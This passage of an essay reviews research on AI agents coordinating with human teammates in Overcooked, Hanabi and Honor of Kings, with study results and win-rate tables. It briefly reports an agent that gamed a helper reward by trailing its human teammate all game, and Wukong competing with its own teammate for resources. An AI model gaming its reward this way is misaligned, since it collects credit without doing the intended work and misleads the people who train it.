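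In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one. It waited for the human to take the soup from that pot while the human was busy filling the other. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in its own preferred direction, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with a human model used both pots and tended to adapt its route to the human's when carrying onions.

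This agent may have done better because its training partner resembled a person, or because the partner was more erratic than a copy of itself and forced it to cope with more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. But two years later, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) got better results than this method by training with varied partners and no human recordings.

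In a method called Fictitious Co-Play, researchers trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: the untrained agent, one that had reached half its final score, and the finished agent. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 of these partners, which no longer changed. The partners followed different conventions because they came from separate training runs, and their skill varied because they included earlier versions of each agent.

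Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with several types of agent. Teams with the new agent served significantly more soups than teams with any other type. The self-play agent did worst, behind both the agent trained with a human model and an agent from a population that had learned together. People also preferred the new agent to each alternative, though the preference over the one trained with a human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

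Training with the older versions made a large difference. The new agent and a model of a human served 10.6 soups per game together. They served 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues trained the agent only with the 32 finished agents, and 8.4 when they used just four training runs but kept all three versions of each agent. At least in these kitchens, practice with less skilled partners apparently mattered more than practice with many separate conventions.

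OpenAI Five played against a large pool of its own past versions but never alongside them. The kitchen experiments suggest that training alongside some of them could have prepared it for weaker or less predictable teammates. Nobody knows how well this would have worked in Dota 2. The past versions all came from one training run, so they may have shared many conventions. Strouse and colleagues also warned that complex games might need an unrealistically large set of partners.

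Training with partners of varied skill also doesn't prepare an agent for partners who want something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person trying to make tomato soup in a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignores the person's goal and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. The agent's training partners had differed in how well they cooked, but all had pursued the same rewards.

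Agents can also be trained with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 people. In the ring kitchen, people scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained on diverse conventions beat that score (p = 0.045). By 2023, an agent could be a slightly better partner than an expert human, but this result covers only one small kitchen with one task.

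### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players build five coloured piles of cards, each running from 1 to 5. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. A perfect score is 25, and the third wrongly played card ends the game.

Success in the card game Hanabi depends on how a partner interprets a hint, and copies of an agent can settle on almost any meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was safe to play, which no human would immediately understand.

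Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, found that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, later collected scores from the research up to that point, including these:

| Agent | With copies of itself | With other agents | With people |
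| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACHA (learned) | 22.7 | 1.0 | Not reported |
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

These scores come from different tests, so small gaps mean little, but some gaps are very large. SAD with its extra task scored 21.1 with other agents and only 9.2 with people, so even an agent that does well with unfamiliar agents can do badly with humans. Intentional AI was the weakest of the five when paired with copies of itself, yet it scored nearly as well with people as the best learned agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that human pairs on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

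Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed their method to stop agents from inventing private codes. Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change its rules, so in training they gave the two partners randomly different colour names. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may receive the hint as "blue". Self-play maximises J(π, π), the expected score when policy π is paired with itself, while other-play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over random colour relabellings φ.

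In the corridor, other-play would swap left and right for one of the walkers in half of the games, so always keeping left would score only 0.5 on average. If there were a third option that relabelling could not change, and it paid 0.9 when both walkers chose it, other-play would choose that. Self-play would choose left or right, because either pays 1 with a copy, and would do worse with strangers.

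Other-Play scored 15.8 with people, a large improvement on 9.2, but the test had few participants, who played one game with each agent. Siu and colleagues then compared Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest agent with hand-written rules. Their 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular because its training was meant for unfamiliar partners.

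Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. People clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork, and generally viewed Other-Play negatively. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with 241 people, found that a team's final score predicted which Hanabi partners people preferred less well than measures such as how varied the agent's actions were. Since scores and preferences do not always match, OpenAI's reports that testers enjoyed playing with its agents are weak evidence of how well the mixed teams coordinated, and win rates alone would not have shown whether people enjoyed playing.

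### Honor of Kings: adding signals

Honor of Kings is much closer to Dota 2. Two teams of five fight along three lanes and try to destroy a building in the enemy base, usually within 10 to 20 minutes. Its publisher, Tencent, trained an agent called Wukong with a form of PPO on teams made up only of agents. Wukong easily beats strong human players. Tencent's researchers tested it and its successors with people, using the full pool of more than 100 heroes and slowing the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds.

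Human players of the game send each other signals by dragging symbols onto a small map, for example to call teammates to a monster. Wukong had no way of using these. In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, published in 2023, Yiming Gao and colleagues turned each signal into a command that named a place on the map, something to do there and a time limit of 20 seconds. They then trained three networks:

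- A command network learned from recordings of top players to predict where a player would be 20 seconds later. The agents used its predictions as plans, which they could also signal to humans.
- An action network, which started as a copy of Wukong, received an extra reward for moving towards the place named in a command.
- A selector learned through self-play to judge which of the available commands was most worth carrying out.

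The 30 participants came half from the top 1% of players and half from the top 30%. They played with these signalling agents, with a baseline version that followed only its own plans, and with a version that obeyed a command picked at random. Their opponents were always five baseline agents. During these tests, agents could exchange signals with humans but not with each other. The teams' win rates were:

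| Agents on the team | One top-30% player | One top-1% player | Two top-1% players | Three top-1% players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random commands | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Signalling | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

The signalling agents had a win rate 10 to 14 percentage points higher than the baseline's in every column. If each group divided its single-human games evenly, there were about 100 games per type of agent. With that few games, chance could account for much of any one difference, but it is much less likely to explain all four.

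The agents followed 73% of the top players' commands, and the top players followed 79% of the agents' commands, slightly more often than they followed each other's. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of agents following commands from the benefit of agents announcing their plans. OpenAI Five couldn't follow commands or announce its plans in its ordinary play.

When teams consisted only of agents and could signal freely, the signalling version beat Wukong in 58% of games. Better communication therefore helped copies too, so the gain does not prove that the baseline agents were badly matched with humans. The baseline's plans also came from a network trained on human games, so it was not purely a product of self-play. An agent without that influence might have done worse with people.

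Players rated their teammates from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). The signalling agents averaged 4.3 to 4.5 and the baseline agents 2.5 to 2.7. The agents that obeyed random commands averaged 1.2 to 1.3, although players found them slightly more responsive than the baseline agents. The researchers concluded that collaboration mattered to players, but less than winning.

### Honor of Kings: helping players with their own goals

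A second experiment the following year complicates that conclusion. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 players what they wanted from a game. The most popular answer was a high individual performance score, ahead of winning. They also wanted to take part in the action, collect resources and have "highlight" moments.

The simplest way to train an agent for this is to reward it whenever its human teammate achieves one of these goals. When the researchers tried this with a model of a human player, the agent learned to follow its teammate around for the whole game. It was rewarded for goals the player would have achieved anyway, and its team's win rate fell so far that the researchers left the agent out of their tests with people.

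Their solution was to reward only the difference the agent made. They first had ordinary Wukong agents play with the human model and trained a network to predict V(s), how well the human would do from situation s with such teammates. For an action a, the gain is:

Δ(s, a) = E[G | s, a] − V(s)

Here G is the human's later success at their own goals. Training kept the usual reward for winning and also made an action more likely if its gain was larger than that of a typical helpful action in the same situation. Half of the training games included the human model, and the rest had only agents, to preserve the agents' ability to win.

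Fifteen top-1% and fifteen top-30% players then each played 20 games with four agents, without knowing whether these were ordinary Wukong agents or the new ones. Their opponents were four Wukong agents and the human model. The results were:

| Measure | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, new agent | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, new agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
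| Player's performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Overall rating of the agents | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players did better at their own goals and liked the new agents much more, although their teams won slightly less. The win rates are consistent with 150 games in each column, and with so few games, drops of 4 or 5 points could be chance. But Gao and colleagues also found a slight drop over 10,000 simulated games, so the drop is probably real. The two experiments suggest that players will accept a few more losses for more attentive teammates, but not the heavy losses that came with random commands.

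Players' comments about Wukong differ sharply from what OpenAI's testers reported. One player wrote that the agents "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued", and another that they rarely paid attention to what the player was doing. In one recorded game, Wukong competed with its human teammate for a monster that the new agent would leave to the player. By the end of training, OpenAI Five shared all its rewards equally among its heroes, which may have made it less likely to compete with teammates like this. The reports may also differ because OpenAI gave only a general impression from people it had chosen, while Tencent's players scored every game.

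Top players still rated Wukong about as good as human teammates (about 3 on this scale), and the others rated it only somewhat worse. Players may have given lower scores because they were told in the instructions that the agents would help with their individual goals, which Wukong had never learned to do.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with diverse partners often fails to make agents reliable with new ones. To prepare agents for strangers without collecting more training partners, their method creates many virtual versions of a game that block certain situations. Partners that have to avoid those situations play imperfectly in many different ways, and the agent practices with them. They report strong results with people as well as with other agents.

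Carroll and colleagues suggested a similar idea in 2019. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and they wondered whether one agent that had to work in any kitchen would learn more general ways of coordinating.

*CooT* (2025) instead uses an agent that learns to adjust to its partner during play. In its human trial, each participant cooked with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. If such methods work well, an agent wouldn't need to have encountered a person's habits in training, as long as it could learn them quickly enough during play.

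*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the way people coordinate by looking at the same thing. Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. The new method also encourages partners to attend to the same prominent objects, which gives them something to coordinate on. In the paper's experiments, this worked better with unfamiliar partners than other-play alone.

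*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires on how cooperative people find a partner, using data from 409 participants in three studies. In one study, 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The games with a human partner make it possible to tell whether people dislike an agent or just find the game frustrating. OpenAI's accounts of its mixed teams don't include this comparison.

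Coordination with strangers remains difficult even for agents that did not learn through self-play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested agents based on leading language models in very simple games, each built to isolate one coordination problem. The agents still struggled, mostly because they understood the problem poorly and reasoned badly about what their partners believed. They played with each other rather than with people, but language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so exposure to human behaviour is evidently not enough by itself to make agents coordinate well with strangers.

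### Why Dota 2 may be more forgiving

A mismatched partner can do more harm in Overcooked or Hanabi than in Dota 2. In a narrow Overcooked kitchen, one cook who walks the wrong way can stop all work. In Hanabi, a few misunderstood hints can end the game. A Dota 2 team with one human still has four agents that work well together, and every hero can earn gold and attack buildings alone. A misunderstanding often means that a hero dies and the team loses some time, which it can make up later.

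Dota 2 also gives agents less opportunity to invent private codes. A hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner reads it correctly, whereas damaging an enemy tower helps the team however teammates interpret it. OpenAI's randomisation may also have helped. Copies with odd items or an assigned lane sometimes played imperfectly, which gave the agents some practice with imperfect teammates, much as in Kang and colleagues' method.

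The Honor of Kings results partly support this. Teams of four baseline agents and one top-1% player won 42% of their games against five agents, compared with the 50% expected if a fifth agent had replaced the player. In Hanabi, replacing a copy with a person cut one learned agent's score from 24 to 9.2. Win rates and Hanabi scores measure different things, but the drop in Hanabi is so much larger that the games probably do differ. Strouse and colleagues similarly write that agents from a trained population have cooperated with people in competitive team games but have done badly in purely cooperative ones like Overcooked.

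The human's skill also mattered a lot in Honor of Kings. Replacing a top-30% player with a top-1% player raised the baseline team's win rate by 19 percentage points, more than adding signals did. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 experiment, by contrast, participants' self-rated experience at Hanabi correlated only weakly with their scores (0.21).

Teams with more humans did much worse. The first top player to replace an agent reduced the baseline team's odds of winning by a factor of about 1.4, the second by a further 2.1 and the third by a further 4.0. If people were simply weaker than agents, each might be expected to reduce the odds by about the same factor. The growing effect could mean that agents can make up for one unfamiliar teammate but not several, though players took part in fewer of these games and the figures are rough. At the OpenAI Five Finals, each team had two humans and three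 agents. In Honor of Kings, teams with that mix won only 26% of their games against five agents.

These figures don't distinguish weak play from poor coordination. Carroll and colleagues distinguished the two in Overcooked by using an agent trained directly on the model of a human player used in testing. Gao and colleagues had a suitable model of a human player in 2024, but they used it to train agents to help players achieve the players' own goals.
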